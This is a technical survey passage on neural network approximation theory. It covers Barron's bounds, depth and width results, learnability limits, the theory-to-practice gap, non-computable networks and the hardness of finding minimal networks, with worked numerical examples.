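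We draw n units at random, each with probability proportional to the size of its output weight. We multiply each drawn unit by A, with the sign of its original weight, and average the results. The expected value of this average equals the whole sum at every point x. Each term is at most A in size, so its variance is at most A², and the average of n independent terms has a variance of at most A²/n. The expected squared error is therefore at most 4R² C_f²/n, and at least one choice of n units has an error no larger than the expected one. Steep sigmoids can replace the threshold units.

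The function f minus a constant lies in the convex hull of the single units scaled up to size 2R C_f. By the approximate Carathéodory theorem, any point in a convex hull is close to an average of a few of its corners. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses this theorem to prove Barron's result.

The choice of units has to depend on the target. *Nonlocal techniques for the analysis of deep ReLU neural network approximations* (2025) recalls Barron's theorem that every linear method suffers the curse of dimensionality on this same class. Fixing the hidden units in advance and adjusting only the output weights is a linear method. Mukherjee and Talukdar report that Yuly Makovoz later reduced the error (not squared) from order n^(−1/2) to order n^(−1/2 − 1/(2d)), which is essentially optimal. With a hundred inputs, this changes the exponent only from 0.5 to 0.505.

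The formula does not include the number of inputs, d, but C_f can depend on it. For some functions this dependence is mild. The bell curve exp(−|x|²/2) has a C_f of at most √d, which is 10 for a hundred inputs. *On the ability of neural nets to express distributions* (2017) lists low-degree polynomials and functions of one weighted sum among the favourable cases, and explains that C_f grows as the function's Fourier transform spreads out.

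It can also grow exponentially. Let

g(t) = 1.061 cos t − 0.354 cos 3t,

which never exceeds 1 in size, although its two amplitudes add up to about √2. Multiply d copies together, one for each input. The product still never exceeds 1, but when it is written as a sum of waves, the amplitudes add up to 2^(d/2) and every frequency vector has length at least √d. So C_f is at least √d · 2^(d/2), which is about 10^16 for a hundred inputs. On a ball of radius 1, Barron's formula then asks for some 5 × 10^34 units to reach a typical error of 0.1. This doesn't prove that so many are necessary, only that the theorem offers no useful guarantee.

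Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, argue that Barron's class escapes the curse because it is a small class. They compare classes of functions by the number of bits needed to specify a member to a given accuracy. By this measure, the version of Barron's class for ReLU units is as complex as the class of functions with (d + 3)/2 derivatives, which is more than fifty derivatives for a hundred inputs. For functions that smooth, the classical rule gives nearly the same rate as Barron's, since ε^(−d/r) with r = d/2 is ε^(−2).

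### Depth

Adding layers is another way to save units. The clearest example uses the tent function, which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. On this interval, two ReLUs compute it exactly:

τ(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½).

Feeding the output of the tent into a second tent produces two teeth. As x goes from 0 to ½, τ(x) rises from 0 to 1, so the second tent produces one complete tooth. As x goes from ½ to 1, τ(x) falls from 1 to 0, and the second tent produces another. Each further composition doubles the number of teeth, so k tents in a row produce 2^(k−1) teeth.

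The graph of a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer bends only where a unit switches on or off, so n units give at most n bends. The sawtooth with 2^(k−1) teeth has 2^k − 1 bends.

| Hidden layers k | Units in the deep network | Teeth | Units needed in a single hidden layer, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 31 |
| 10 | 20 | 512 | 1,023 |
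| 20 | 40 | 524,288 | 1,048,575 |

The problem remains even if the network only has to approximate the sawtooth. A function with far fewer bends stays on one side of the value ½ across many teeth, while the sawtooth keeps crossing it, so the two are on opposite sides of it about half the time. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, used this to prove that for every k there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units can approximate to a mean difference below 1/64. For k = 10 the theorem shows no saving, because the deep network has 3,012 units and the bound for the shallower one is only 1,024. For k = 20 the deep network has 24,012 units, while a network with at most 20 layers would need more than 1,048,576. The number of bends is at most roughly the number of units raised to the power of the number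 of layers, so adding layers raises this limit much faster than adding units.

However, the sawtooth is an extreme target. With twenty tents its slope is about a million, so moving x by one millionth can take the output from 0 to 1. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that the advantage of depth disappears here if one measures a network by a norm that accounts for the size of its weights, instead of by its number of units. If each tent is at most half as high, its output stays on the rising half of the next one, so composing them can only shrink the original tent, not add teeth.

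Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, found a gap that does not rely on such steep functions. For every sufficiently large d, they construct a function of d inputs and a probability distribution over them. A network with two hidden layers and a width of order d^(19/4) computes the function exactly, but every network with one hidden layer has a mean squared error under that distribution above a fixed constant c unless its width exceeds c e^(cd), however large its weights are. For ReLUs, sigmoids and threshold units, the slope of the function and the weights of the deeper network grow only polynomially with d.

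Eldan and Shamir's function depends almost entirely on the input vector's distance from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can approximate it easily, because the first layer can approximate x₁² + x₂² + ⋯ with a set of units for each input, and the second can apply a function of one variable to the total. A unit in a single hidden layer varies only in the direction of its weight vector, so its Fourier transform lies on one line through the origin. Eldan and Shamir choose the distribution of inputs so that each line thickens into a tube. When the number of inputs d is large, the tubes of k units cover only about k e^(−d) of a large sphere, whereas the Fourier transform of a function of distance is spread evenly in all directions. A network with one hidden layer therefore needs exponentially many units. The theorem covers one specially built function and leaves its constants unspecified,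 so it does not establish how many inputs there must be before the gap matters. Eldan and Shamir conjecture that many other functions of distance behave the same way.

Depth does not remove the curse of dimensionality for smooth functions in general. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe a theorem by Michael Kohler and Sophie Langer in which a network can reach the same accuracy with either a width of order M^d and moderate depth or a depth of order M^d and fixed width. M grows as the allowed error shrinks.

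A deep network can't be arbitrarily narrow. Boris Hanin and Mark Sellke proved in 2017 that for ReLU networks with d inputs and one output, the minimum width for uniform approximation is d + 1. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) shows that no continuous monotone activation function (one that only rises or only falls) allows a smaller width. With one input and width 1, such a network computes a composition of monotone functions, which is monotone and so cannot approximate x² on the interval from −1 to 1. With two inputs and width 2, the layers can bend and stretch the plane but cannot move a point out of a ring that surrounds it. The minimum width also depends on the number of outputs and, as Yang, Zhou and Zhou (2025) stress in *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation*, on the activation function.

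### Information in the digits of the weights

Without the continuity condition, the number of weights does not have to grow as the required accuracy increases. In 1999 Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus proved that, with a specially built activation function, a network of fixed size can approximate every continuous function on the cube to any accuracy. Only the values of the weights change with the target and the accuracy. *Notes on ridge functions and neural networks* (2020) describes the activation function as sigmoidal, strictly increasing and analytic, so its graph can look ordinary. The same work gives a version for d inputs with d units in the first hidden layer and 2d + 2 in the second, so 302 hidden units are enough for 100 inputs at any accuracy.

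The construction combines Kolmogorov's theorem, which reduces the target to functions of one variable, with an activation function that contains near-copies of all such functions. According to *Deep Network Approximation* (2021), the activation function of Maiorov and Pinkus has no closed formula, and no efficient algorithm evaluates it. *Elementary superexpressive activations* (2021), also by Yarotsky, shows that a simpler choice, sine and arcsine together, is enough. Most activation functions in practical use lack this property, according to *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* (2026). *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (2026) extends the fixed-size results to approximating a function together with its derivatives.

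Mao and Xu give an example with one input and only three weights:

f(x) = θ₁ cos(θ₂ cos⌊θ₃x⌋),

where ⌊t⌋ is t rounded down to a whole number. The weight θ₃ divides the interval from 0 to 1 into steps, and θ₁ sets the overall scale. The single number θ₂ must then produce the right value on every step at once. Such a number always exists, because the numbers cos 0, cos 1, cos 2 and so on satisfy no linear equation with whole-number coefficients. As θ₂ increases, the products θ₂ cos 0, θ₂ cos 1 and so on, seen as angles, therefore come as close as desired to every combination of angles.

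The drawback is the size of θ₂. To approximate x² to within 0.1, we can use forty steps and allow an error of 0.05 on each. A random θ₂ gets any one step right with a probability of a few per cent, and all forty right about once in 10^57 tries, so a suitable θ₂ typically has nearly sixty digits. An ordinary staircase with forty output weights, each accurate to one or two digits, holds about the same amount of information.

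Deep ReLU networks show a milder form of this effect. Yarotsky and later researchers proved that networks of fixed width and growing depth can approximate functions with r derivatives using only about ε^(−d/(2r)) weights, the square root of the number in the classical bound. Mao and Xu calculate how many bits each weight needs. In most of the methods they examine, including shallow networks, this number grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights. In the deep construction, a change in one early weight can grow at every later layer, and their estimate grows with the square of the number of weights. By this estimate, the deep network uses more bits in total than classical methods. Mao and Xu say that a more careful construction might reduce the total, but no construction can get below order ε^(−d/r) bits.

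The classical theorems do not cover networks on real computers, where weights and inputs are floating-point numbers with a fixed number of digits and every operation rounds its result. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves that floating-point networks can still exactly reproduce any target function after its values are rounded to floating-point numbers. The result also covers interval arithmetic, which uses lower and upper bounds on each input to compute bounds on the output. For a suitable network, the output bounds match the target's true range. As a corollary, programs that use only floating-point additions and multiplications, without loops or branches, can compute anything that a halting floating-point program can.

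Exactness is possible because the number of inputs is finite, but the networks can be huge. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a function from one such number to another is a table with 4.3 billion entries. A fixed architecture with W weights of 32 bits each can produce at most 2^(32W) different networks. To be able to represent every possible table, it therefore needs at least 4.3 billion weights with one input, and about 1.8 × 10^19 with two.

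### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, take a sequence of vectors as input, one for each token (a word or part of a word). Their attention layers combine information from different positions, and ordinary feedforward layers then process each position separately. Chulhee Yun and colleagues proved the main density theorem for transformers in 2019, as cited in *Transformers Are Universally Consistent* (2025). They showed that transformers can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences that is zero outside a bounded region, provided that the input includes information about each token's position. Without this information, reordering the input tokens would only reorder the outputs, so each word would get the same output in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog".

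*A unified framework for establishing the universal approximation of transformer-type architectures* (2025) reviews extensions to forms of attention that need less computation because each token attends to only some of the others. Rates of approximation are known for narrower classes of targets, such as those with a structured memory of earlier inputs. *Progressive Approximation in Deep Residual Networks* (2026) still requires a compact set of inputs, among other conditions, and relies on the feedforward part of each layer for universality.

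### Why real tasks may need fewer weights

The lower bounds apply to the hardest function to approximate in a large class, and the functions that people want to compute may be much simpler. Tomaso Poggio and colleagues propose that compositional sparsity sets these functions apart. A function is compositionally sparse if it is built from simpler functions that each take only a few inputs. For example, a function of eight variables might combine them in pairs, then combine the four results in pairs, and then combine the last two, using seven two-variable functions in all.

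A deep network can copy this structure and approximate each part separately, so the curse of dimensionality applies only to the two inputs of each part. The position paper *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) gives the size of such a network as on the order of d ε^(−2) weights, compared with ε^(−d) for a single hidden layer. For eight inputs and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 800 weights instead of 100 million. This works only if small errors in the parts don't grow too much on their way to the output, which holds if each part has a moderate slope.

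These counts don't measure the size of the weights, which mattered greatly for the sawtooth. In *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026) limit a norm of the weights instead of their number, and find that deep networks still avoid the curse of dimensionality on compositionally sparse targets.

Poggio and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that real tasks have this structure because the wiring of the human cortex imposes it, and that language reflects it. In 2024 Poggio and Maia Fraser gave a more general reason, that every function a computer can compute efficiently is compositionally sparse. A program that finishes in a polynomial number of steps is a chain of simple operations, each with only a few inputs. Sutherland mentions the related classical result that a network of size of order T² can compute any function of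 bits that a program computes in T steps. The position paper concludes that deep networks of polynomial size can approximate every efficiently computable function.

*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) questions whether the structure is universal. Its counterexample is the path of a mass under the gravity of many other masses, which does not come from a few functions with a few inputs each. The strength of this counterexample depends on what counts as "few". A computer can simulate the motion by adding up the forces between pairs of masses over many short time steps, so a sparse description exists. But the number of parts grows with the number of masses and the length of the forecast, and when the motion is chaotic, small errors in the parts grow quickly.

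Poggio and Fraser's result also explains less because it is so general. It covers every task for which an efficient program exists, including tasks that nobody knows how to learn from examples, such as decrypting messages with a fixed secret key.

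## Do the theorems say that the function can be learned from data?

In 1989, Hornik and colleagues concluded from their theorem that if a network fails in an application, the cause must be "inadequate learning", too few hidden units, or a target that the inputs do not fully determine.

The list is complete only if "inadequate learning" covers everything that can go wrong between the data and the weights. A network can have plenty of units, a noise-free target and zero error on every training example, and still be wrong elsewhere because the examples don't determine the function. Calling this inadequate learning suggests that a better method would have helped, but sometimes none would. The list also omits inputs outside the region of approximation, where the theorem does not apply.

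Hornik and colleagues knew that learning needed a separate proof. By learning they meant consistent estimation, in which the network approaches the target as the number of examples grows without limit. They cited work by one of them, White, on the "method of sieves", which lets the number of hidden units grow with the number of examples, but slowly enough to avoid overfitting, which is fitting the chance features of a particular sample. Consistency alone does not establish how many examples a given accuracy requires or how to compute the weights.

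Two years later Hornik was less careful. He wrote in the abstract of his 1991 paper that "continuous mappings can be learned uniformly over compact input sets", and in the introduction he called networks potential "universal learning machines". The theorem he was describing is only about approximation, and its proof involves no examples or training method.

### What a finite set of examples leaves open

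Suppose the target is x² on the interval from 0 to 1, and the examples give its exact value at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function x² + sin(10πx) has the same values at all eleven points, because the sine is zero there. At x = 0.05, however, it equals 1.0025, while x² is 0.0025. Both functions are continuous, so networks can approximate both, and both fit the examples exactly. Choosing x² requires an assumption about smoothness or simplicity that comes from neither the data nor the approximation theorem.

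Hornik and colleagues also proved that a network with n hidden units can fit any n distinct points exactly, whatever their labels. One way is to choose a direction along which all the points have different positions, then build a step function with one step per point. A thousand threshold units can therefore reproduce the results of a thousand coin tosses, so a perfect fit by such a network is not evidence that it has learned a pattern.

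The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this kind of flexibility. For a class of yes-or-no functions, it is the largest n for which the class can label some set of n points in all 2^n possible ways. A single threshold unit with two inputs has a VC dimension of 3. It can label three points in all eight ways if they do not lie on one line, but any four points have at least one labelling that it cannot produce. For the corners of a square, XOR is such a labelling.

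A class of functions with finite VC dimension D is PAC learnable if computing time is ignored. The number of random examples needed is D divided by the allowed error rate, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, provided the learner picks a function from the class that fits them all. If the VC dimension is infinite, no fixed number of examples is enough for every target and every distribution of inputs. The flexibility that makes networks of unlimited width universal approximators also lets them fit any labels on any number of points, so their VC dimension is infinite and they have no such guarantee.

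Fixing the architecture restores the guarantee, because the VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights in L layers is at most of order W L log W. For networks with numerical outputs, theorists use a similar measure called the pseudodimension. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) quotes the standard result that a bounded class with pseudodimension D needs on the order of D/ε² examples for a mean squared error of ε. With D = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about a million examples, ignoring constants. These bounds apply to the network in the class that fits the examples best, and finding that network can be NP-hard.

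### When the error must be small everywhere

The universal approximation theorems for continuous functions guarantee a small error at every point, while the VC bounds concern the average error. Berner and colleagues asked how many examples a learner needs to achieve a small error at every point. They assume that the target is itself a ReLU network of a known architecture, so the approximation error is zero. The learner may choose each sample point based on earlier results, receives the target's exact values, and has unlimited computing time.

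They consider all ReLU networks with d inputs, L layers of weights (so L − 1 hidden layers), up to 3d units in each hidden layer, and every weight between −c and c. To reconstruct all of these to within 1/1024 at every point of the cube, any algorithm needs at least

2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2))

samples. The table evaluates this formula for a shallow network with small weights and for a deeper one with somewhat larger weights.

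| Inputs d | Samples needed, at least (L = 3, c = 1) | Samples needed, at least (L = 7, c = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 62,208 |
| 3 | 5,832 | 3.5 × 10^21 |
| 5 | 24 million | 2.8 × 10^41 |
| 10 | 6.0 × 10^17 | 8.7 × 10^97 |
| 15 | 2.1 × 10^29 | 1.3 × 10^160 |

The proof relies on a narrow bump placed between the samples. With ten inputs, the cube has ten billion cells of side 0.1, so a billion samples leave at least nine tenths of them empty. A small ReLU network can compute a function that is zero everywhere except for a bump inside one empty cell. The learner receives the value zero at every sample, and would receive the same zeros if the bump pointed down. It must give the same answer in both cases, so in one of them its error is at least the height of the bump. Choosing the sample points cleverly doesn't help, because the zeros don't show where the bump is. Choosing them at random doesn't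 help either, because most cells remain empty whichever points the learner draws.

The height of the bump depends on how steep the network can be. Each layer can multiply the slope by roughly the size of its weights times its width, so a deep network can fit a tall spike into a very small cell. This is why the formula includes depth and weight size. To keep the bump's height below ε, the learner has to shrink the width of the cells in proportion to ε, which takes on the order of ε^(−d) samples.

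An upper bound has the same dependence on ε. The learner samples on a fine grid and uses the nearest known value, much like the staircase, and the network's limited slope limits the error. The two bounds are otherwise far apart. For one input, three layers and c = 1, the lower bound is 6 samples and the upper bound is 9,216. Berner and colleagues conjecture that neither is quite optimal.

By contrast, a polynomial in one variable with m coefficients can be determined from m examples at different points. A ReLU network with a few dozen weights can contain a spike that a similar number of examples would not reveal. Such spikes also limit attempts to copy a network by querying it, unless the copier has further information about the weights.

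To test whether ordinary training has this problem, Berner and colleagues generated "teacher" networks with random weights and trained "student" networks on samples of their outputs. They used one and three inputs, 40 teachers, and sample sizes of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. For each combination, they trained students of three widths with three batch sizes and three random seeds, for 8,640 runs in total. They then looked at how the best training setup did on the teacher where it performed worst. The largest error was clearly above the average error throughout, and with one input it seemed to level off as they added samples. In one case with 100 samples, the largest error was 0.0027 and the average error was 0.00024. The difference came from spikes in the teacher's output that fell between the samples, as in the proof.

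Experiments with one and three inputs cannot test exponential growth in the number of inputs. The theorem is also a worst-case result. Every algorithm fails on at least one target, but Berner and colleagues leave open whether typical targets are as hard to learn. The theorem applies only to ReLU networks, and only if the learner has no information about the target beyond the architecture and the limits on the weights. If the target is known to be close to a low-degree polynomial, one could fit the polynomial without deep learning and then write it as a network.

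### The theory-to-practice gap

Approximation rates such as Yarotsky's and Barron's describe how fast the best possible error falls as the network grows. Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, tested whether trained networks approach these rates. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with between one and twenty hidden layers on known functions of up to eight variables. Each training set contained random points with exact function values, usually no more than about a thousand points, and each result is an average over 20 such sets. Training stopped when the mean squared error on the examples fell to 5 × 10^(−7), or after 50,000 passes through the data. Some runs used higher numerical precision and a much stricter target.

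For comparison, they used compressed sensing, which looks for a combination of a few polynomials, out of about three thousand candidates, that fits the data. It is among the best methods known for smooth functions, and theorems guarantee that suitable networks can do equally well.

| Target function | Compressed sensing | Best trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Very smooth, eight variables | Nearly 8 correct digits | No more than 3 digits |
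| Less smooth, eight variables | Error of about 0.02 | Error about five times smaller |
| 1 where the inputs add up to 0 or more, 0 elsewhere (two or four variables) | Does not converge | No more than 2 digits |

The first row is the clearest sign of a gap, because its function, exp(−(cos x₁ + ⋯ + cos x₈)/64), is about as easy a target as eight variables allow. In the second row, however, the networks did better.

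A steep ramp made of two ReLUs comes close in the mean to the jump in the last row, but for a typical error of 0.001 its weights have to reach about a million. Adcock and Dexter started training from weights near zero, which they had found necessary to make training work at all. The weights never grew large enough, even though the network had enough units and the target was free of noise. Some of the largest networks reached the required error on the examples but produced spurious spikes between them.

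Adcock and Dexter also proved that the gap can be closed for very smooth functions, with an architecture and training procedure that match compressed sensing using the same number of examples. But the network imitates the polynomials, so it performs well only where compressed sensing does, and it lacks the flexibility that let ordinary networks outperform compressed sensing in the second row. Adcock and Dexter caution that their experiments cover one family of architectures and one error measure, and that some of the countless other variations would undoubtedly do better.

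Better algorithms cannot close the gap in general. In *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) considered all functions that ReLU networks approximate at a speed α, meaning that for every n, some network with n nonzero weights has an error of at most n^(−α) at every point. They proved that, however large α is, an algorithm that only has samples of a function with d inputs needs at least on the order of ε^(−d) of them to guarantee an error of ε everywhere. With ten inputs and an error of 0.01, that is about 10^20 samples, ignoring constants, even though ten weights are enough for that error when α is 2. If the networks can be arbitrarily deep, no algorithm with m samples can guarantee an error that shrinks as fast as m^(−β), for any β > 0.

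Far fewer samples are enough if only the mean squared error has to be small. With α = 2, about ε^(−3) samples are enough for a typical error of ε, whatever the number of inputs. For an error of 0.01, that is a million samples. As α grows, the number approaches ε^(−2), or 10,000 for the same error. No algorithm can reach error ε for every function in the class with fewer than about ε^(−2/3) samples. The ε^(−3) and ε^(−2) figures don't account for running time, so an algorithm that achieves them might still be far too slow to use.

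Classical approximation has no such gap. Polynomials of degree n in d variables have about n^d coefficients, and about that many samples are enough to match the accuracy of the best such polynomial. Grohs and Voigtlaender conclude that their findings "disqualify" deep learning where high uniform accuracy is required, if all that is known about the function is that networks approximate it well. But engineers who want a guarantee at every point usually know more, such as a bound on the function's slope or an equation it satisfies, and the theorem does not cover those cases.

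### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can compute

Even unlimited data of unlimited precision may not be enough. In *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) studied how to recover an unknown list of N numbers, x, from fewer than N measurements, y = Ax. This problem arises in MRI when the scanner measures only part of the signal to save time. Many x fit the measurements, so a standard approach is to prefer solutions with a small total size |x₁| + |x₂| + ⋯, which tends to select an x with few nonzero entries. The network's task is to map the measurements to such a solution.

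The training data consist of the matrix A, a finite set of measurement vectors and the corresponding solutions, all rounded. The algorithm can obtain these numbers to any finite precision, but never exactly. Computers normally work this way. Even 1/3 has no exact form in binary floating-point arithmetic (Thesing and Hansen, 2023, *Which neural networks can be computed by an algorithm?*).

An example with two unknowns and one measurement shows what can go wrong. Find x₁ and x₂ with the smallest |x₁| + |x₂| such that

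a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1,

where a₁ and a₂ are close to 1. The cheapest solution puts everything on the unknown with the larger coefficient. If a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.999999, it is (1, 0). If a₂ = 1.000001, it is (0, 0.999999). A change of two millionths in the input makes the solution jump by about 1.4. When the coefficients are exactly equal, every point on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is a solution.

Now suppose an algorithm could always come within 0.5 of a solution, and its input is a₁ = a₂ = 1, given as ever more precise approximations that all equal 1. It must answer after reading finitely many of them. Those approximations also fit a value of a₂ slightly above 1 and one slightly below, so it would give the same answer for those inputs. But the solutions for those two inputs are about 1.4 apart, so no answer is within 0.5 of both. A correct network exists for each a₁ and a₂, since it only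 has to output the right pair of numbers, but the algorithm cannot determine which network that is. A randomized algorithm can pick one of the two solutions at random and be right half the time.

Solved examples do not help, because the solution to the rounded problem may be on the wrong side of the jump. Getting close to the minimum is not enough either, because a nearly optimal value does not imply a nearly optimal solution, as Colbrook stresses in the lecture slides *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*. In the example with a₂ = 1.000001, the point (1, 0) has a total size of 1, close to the true minimum of 0.999999, but it is far from the point that attains that minimum. The usual condition number, which measures how sensitive a linear problem is to errors, does not reveal this difficulty, since it equals 1, the best possible value, for a single equation like this one.

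Colbrook and colleagues' main theorem turns such jumps into a statement about digits. For every whole number K above 2 and every number of training examples L, there is a class of problems for which all of the following hold:

- no algorithm can compute a network accurate to K digits, and no randomized algorithm can do so with a probability above ½;
- some algorithm achieves K − 1 digits, but any such algorithm may need arbitrarily many training data;
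- some algorithm achieves K − 2 digits from only L training data.

The mathematician picks K first, and the class of problems depends on it. If the 1 on the right-hand side of the example is replaced by 2 × 10^(−K), the two solutions are about 2.8 × 10^(−K) apart, so every algorithm is off by about 1.4 × 10^(−K) on one of them and misses the K-th digit. But the answer (0, 0) is always within about 2 × 10^(−K) of the solution, which is good enough for K − 1 digits. (The example is too simple to reproduce the middle part of the theorem, where K − 1 digits are possible but hard to reach.) The theorem therefore does not set a universal limit on the accuracy of neural networks. For K = 10, it describes problems on which eight digits are easy to get, and that is enough for most purposes. The theorem matters in practice where a jump is large enough to change, say, a diagnosis.

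Colbrook and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two kinds of network, each trained on 8,000 examples with 20 unknowns and 19 measurements. On a class built for K = 1, where the goal is an error of 0.1, the errors were about 0.30 and 0.26. Increasing the precision of the input from 10 to 30 binary digits barely changed them. On a class built for K = 6, the errors were 0.000003 and 0.0000015, again slightly above the goal.

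The obstacle comes mainly from the problem, not from the use of neural networks. If a conventional program could compute the solutions accurately, one could use it to build the network, so where no network is computable, no other method works either. Thesing and Hansen show that if any algorithm can compute a family of functions from samples to within ε, then another algorithm can compute ReLU networks that approximate them to within 12ε. The number of samples in their construction can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. They also stress that these limits do not depend on whether P = NP. A proof that P = NP would speed up many searches, but the missing digits of the input would still be unknown.

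*Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (2022) extends the analysis to inputs that are computable numbers, meaning numbers that some program can print to any desired accuracy. This addresses the suspicion that the trouble comes only from exotic real numbers that no computer would handle.

The problem disappears under suitable conditions. In the example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both sparse and produce almost the same measurement. Colbrook and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the matrix A has the robust null space property, which ensures that sparse vectors far apart produce clearly different measurements. They then give an algorithm that constructs accurate and stable networks, called FIRENETs. The error falls exponentially with the number of layers until it reaches the level of the noise and of the signal's departure from sparsity. Randomly chosen measurements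 of the kind used in MRI have the property with high probability if there are enough of them.

They compared a FIRENET with AUTOMAP, a trained network for MRI reconstruction, on the same brain image and measurements. Tiny, deliberately chosen disturbances completely deformed AUTOMAP's picture, while the FIRENET's stayed intact under disturbances at least as large. Since an algorithm had computed a stable network for this case, non-computability cannot explain AUTOMAP's instability. A stable network can still be inaccurate. Another network, trained on noisy measurements of ellipses, withstood disturbances but removed a line of small text added to the image.

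Computing the best weights can be impossible for a different reason. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that, for one shallow architecture, no algorithm can always approximate the weights that minimize the training error. This result is about the weights, not the function the network computes. Swapping two hidden units, for instance, changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same. An algorithm could therefore fail to approximate the best weights and still produce a network whose outputs are nearly as good.

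### Fixing the architecture in advance

Bastounis and colleagues proved a result about classification that concerns ordinary training more directly. Networks that classify images correctly often change their answer after a tiny change to the image. A classifier is stable if such small changes don't affect its answer. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021, published in a journal in 2025) proves that for many simple classification problems, networks exist that are both accurate and stable, but any procedure that trains ReLU networks of a fixed architecture produces a network that is inaccurate or unstable.

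The result assumes that the number of layers and units is fixed before training. Bastounis and colleagues add that variable dimensions are necessary for stability, so the theorem does not cover a procedure that can enlarge or reshape the network. It also concerns particular families of classification problems constructed for the proof, and does not establish that a given image classifier is unstable because its dimensions were fixed. Universal approximation does not prevent this instability, because it allows the network to be as large as needed to approximate the target function, whereas someone who trains a network usually has to choose its size before knowing how large it needs to be.

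## How hard is it to find the weights when the function is fully known?

If the target comes with a circuit that computes it, and the network may have any architecture, the weights can be read off the circuit without a search. A circuit combines bits with AND, OR and NOT gates, and *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) gives a replacement for each gate. AND and OR become the two hidden units of the XOR network, which compare the sum x + y with thresholds of 1.5 for AND and 0.5 for OR. "Not x" is 1 − x, which doesn't need its own unit because the next unit can use a negative weight and a shifted threshold.

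The formula (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₄) takes three units, one for each bracket and one for the "and" that joins them. The first bracket is true when x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃ is at least 0.5, which is the same as x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ −0.5.

| Unit | Weighted sum | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| First bracket, c₁ | x₁ − x₂ + x₃ | −0.5 |
| Second bracket, c₂ | −x₁ + x₂ + x₄ | −0.5 |
| Output | c₁ + c₂ | 1.5 |

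On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), both sums in the first layer are 0, so both brackets are true and the output is 1. On (1, 0, 0, 0), the second sum is −1 and the output is 0.

The network needs about one unit per gate, and sometimes fewer. Adding two binary numbers means adding two digits and a carry in each column. The new carry is 1 when these three bits sum to at least 1.5, and the digit to write down is 1 when their sum minus twice the new carry is at least 0.5. Two threshold units per column are therefore enough, so 128 units can add two 64-bit numbers. ReLUs also work, with max(0, x + y − 1) for "and" and 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y) for "or". If the architecture allows connections only between neighbouring layers, the network needs a few more units to pass values along.

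Software can do the same for transformers. *Tracr* (Lindner et al., 2023) presents a compiler that turns programs in RASP, a small language for transformer computations, into the weights of a standard transformer. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), Tracr uses the attention matrices to encode the program's rules for pairing positions, stores functions with finitely many inputs as lookup tables, and approximates continuous functions to a required accuracy. Tracr is meant to give researchers networks whose workings are known in advance, so that they can test interpretability tools on them. The compiled weights do not resemble trained ones, but *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes later work that translates compiled transformers into ones with more realistic weights.

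### The smallest network

Even with a circuit for a function, some questions about the function can be hard to answer. The three-unit network above outputs 1 on some input because its formula can be satisfied, which one can check by trying all sixteen inputs to its four variables. Deciding whether any given formula of this kind can be satisfied is the 3-SAT problem. It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether a compiled network ever outputs anything but 0, even though writing down its weights takes almost no time.

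Lee (2026), in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, uses this to show that finding the smallest network is hard. The input is a target function, given as a ReLU network with rational weights, and an allowed error ε. The task is to compute the smallest total number of hidden units with which a two-hidden-layer ReLU network with arbitrary real weights can approximate the target to within ε.

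Lee measures the error by raising its size at each point to a power p, integrating over the whole input space, and taking the p-th root. The theorem holds for every finite p ≥ 1, so it covers absolute error (p = 1) and squared error (p = 2) but not uniform error. It holds for every fixed number of inputs and outputs, even one of each.

The reduction translates a 3-SAT formula with n variables into a target network with one input x between 0 and 1. The network extracts the first n binary digits of x, which represent an assignment of true and false to the variables. It compares x with ½ to get the first digit, removes that digit, doubles the remainder, and repeats. It then checks whether the assignment satisfies the formula. The output is 1 on a short interval for each satisfying assignment, and 0 for every x if there is none. In the example above, 0.78125 is 0.11001 in binary, so its first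 four binary digits give the satisfying assignment (1, 1, 0, 0). The target is 1 on an interval of width 1/128 around 0.78125.

ReLUs can only approximate the jump at ½ with a steep ramp, so some values of x give "digits" between 0 and 1. A penalty in the last step keeps these from being counted as a satisfying assignment. Lee also adds a very low bump elsewhere, so that the target is never exactly zero.

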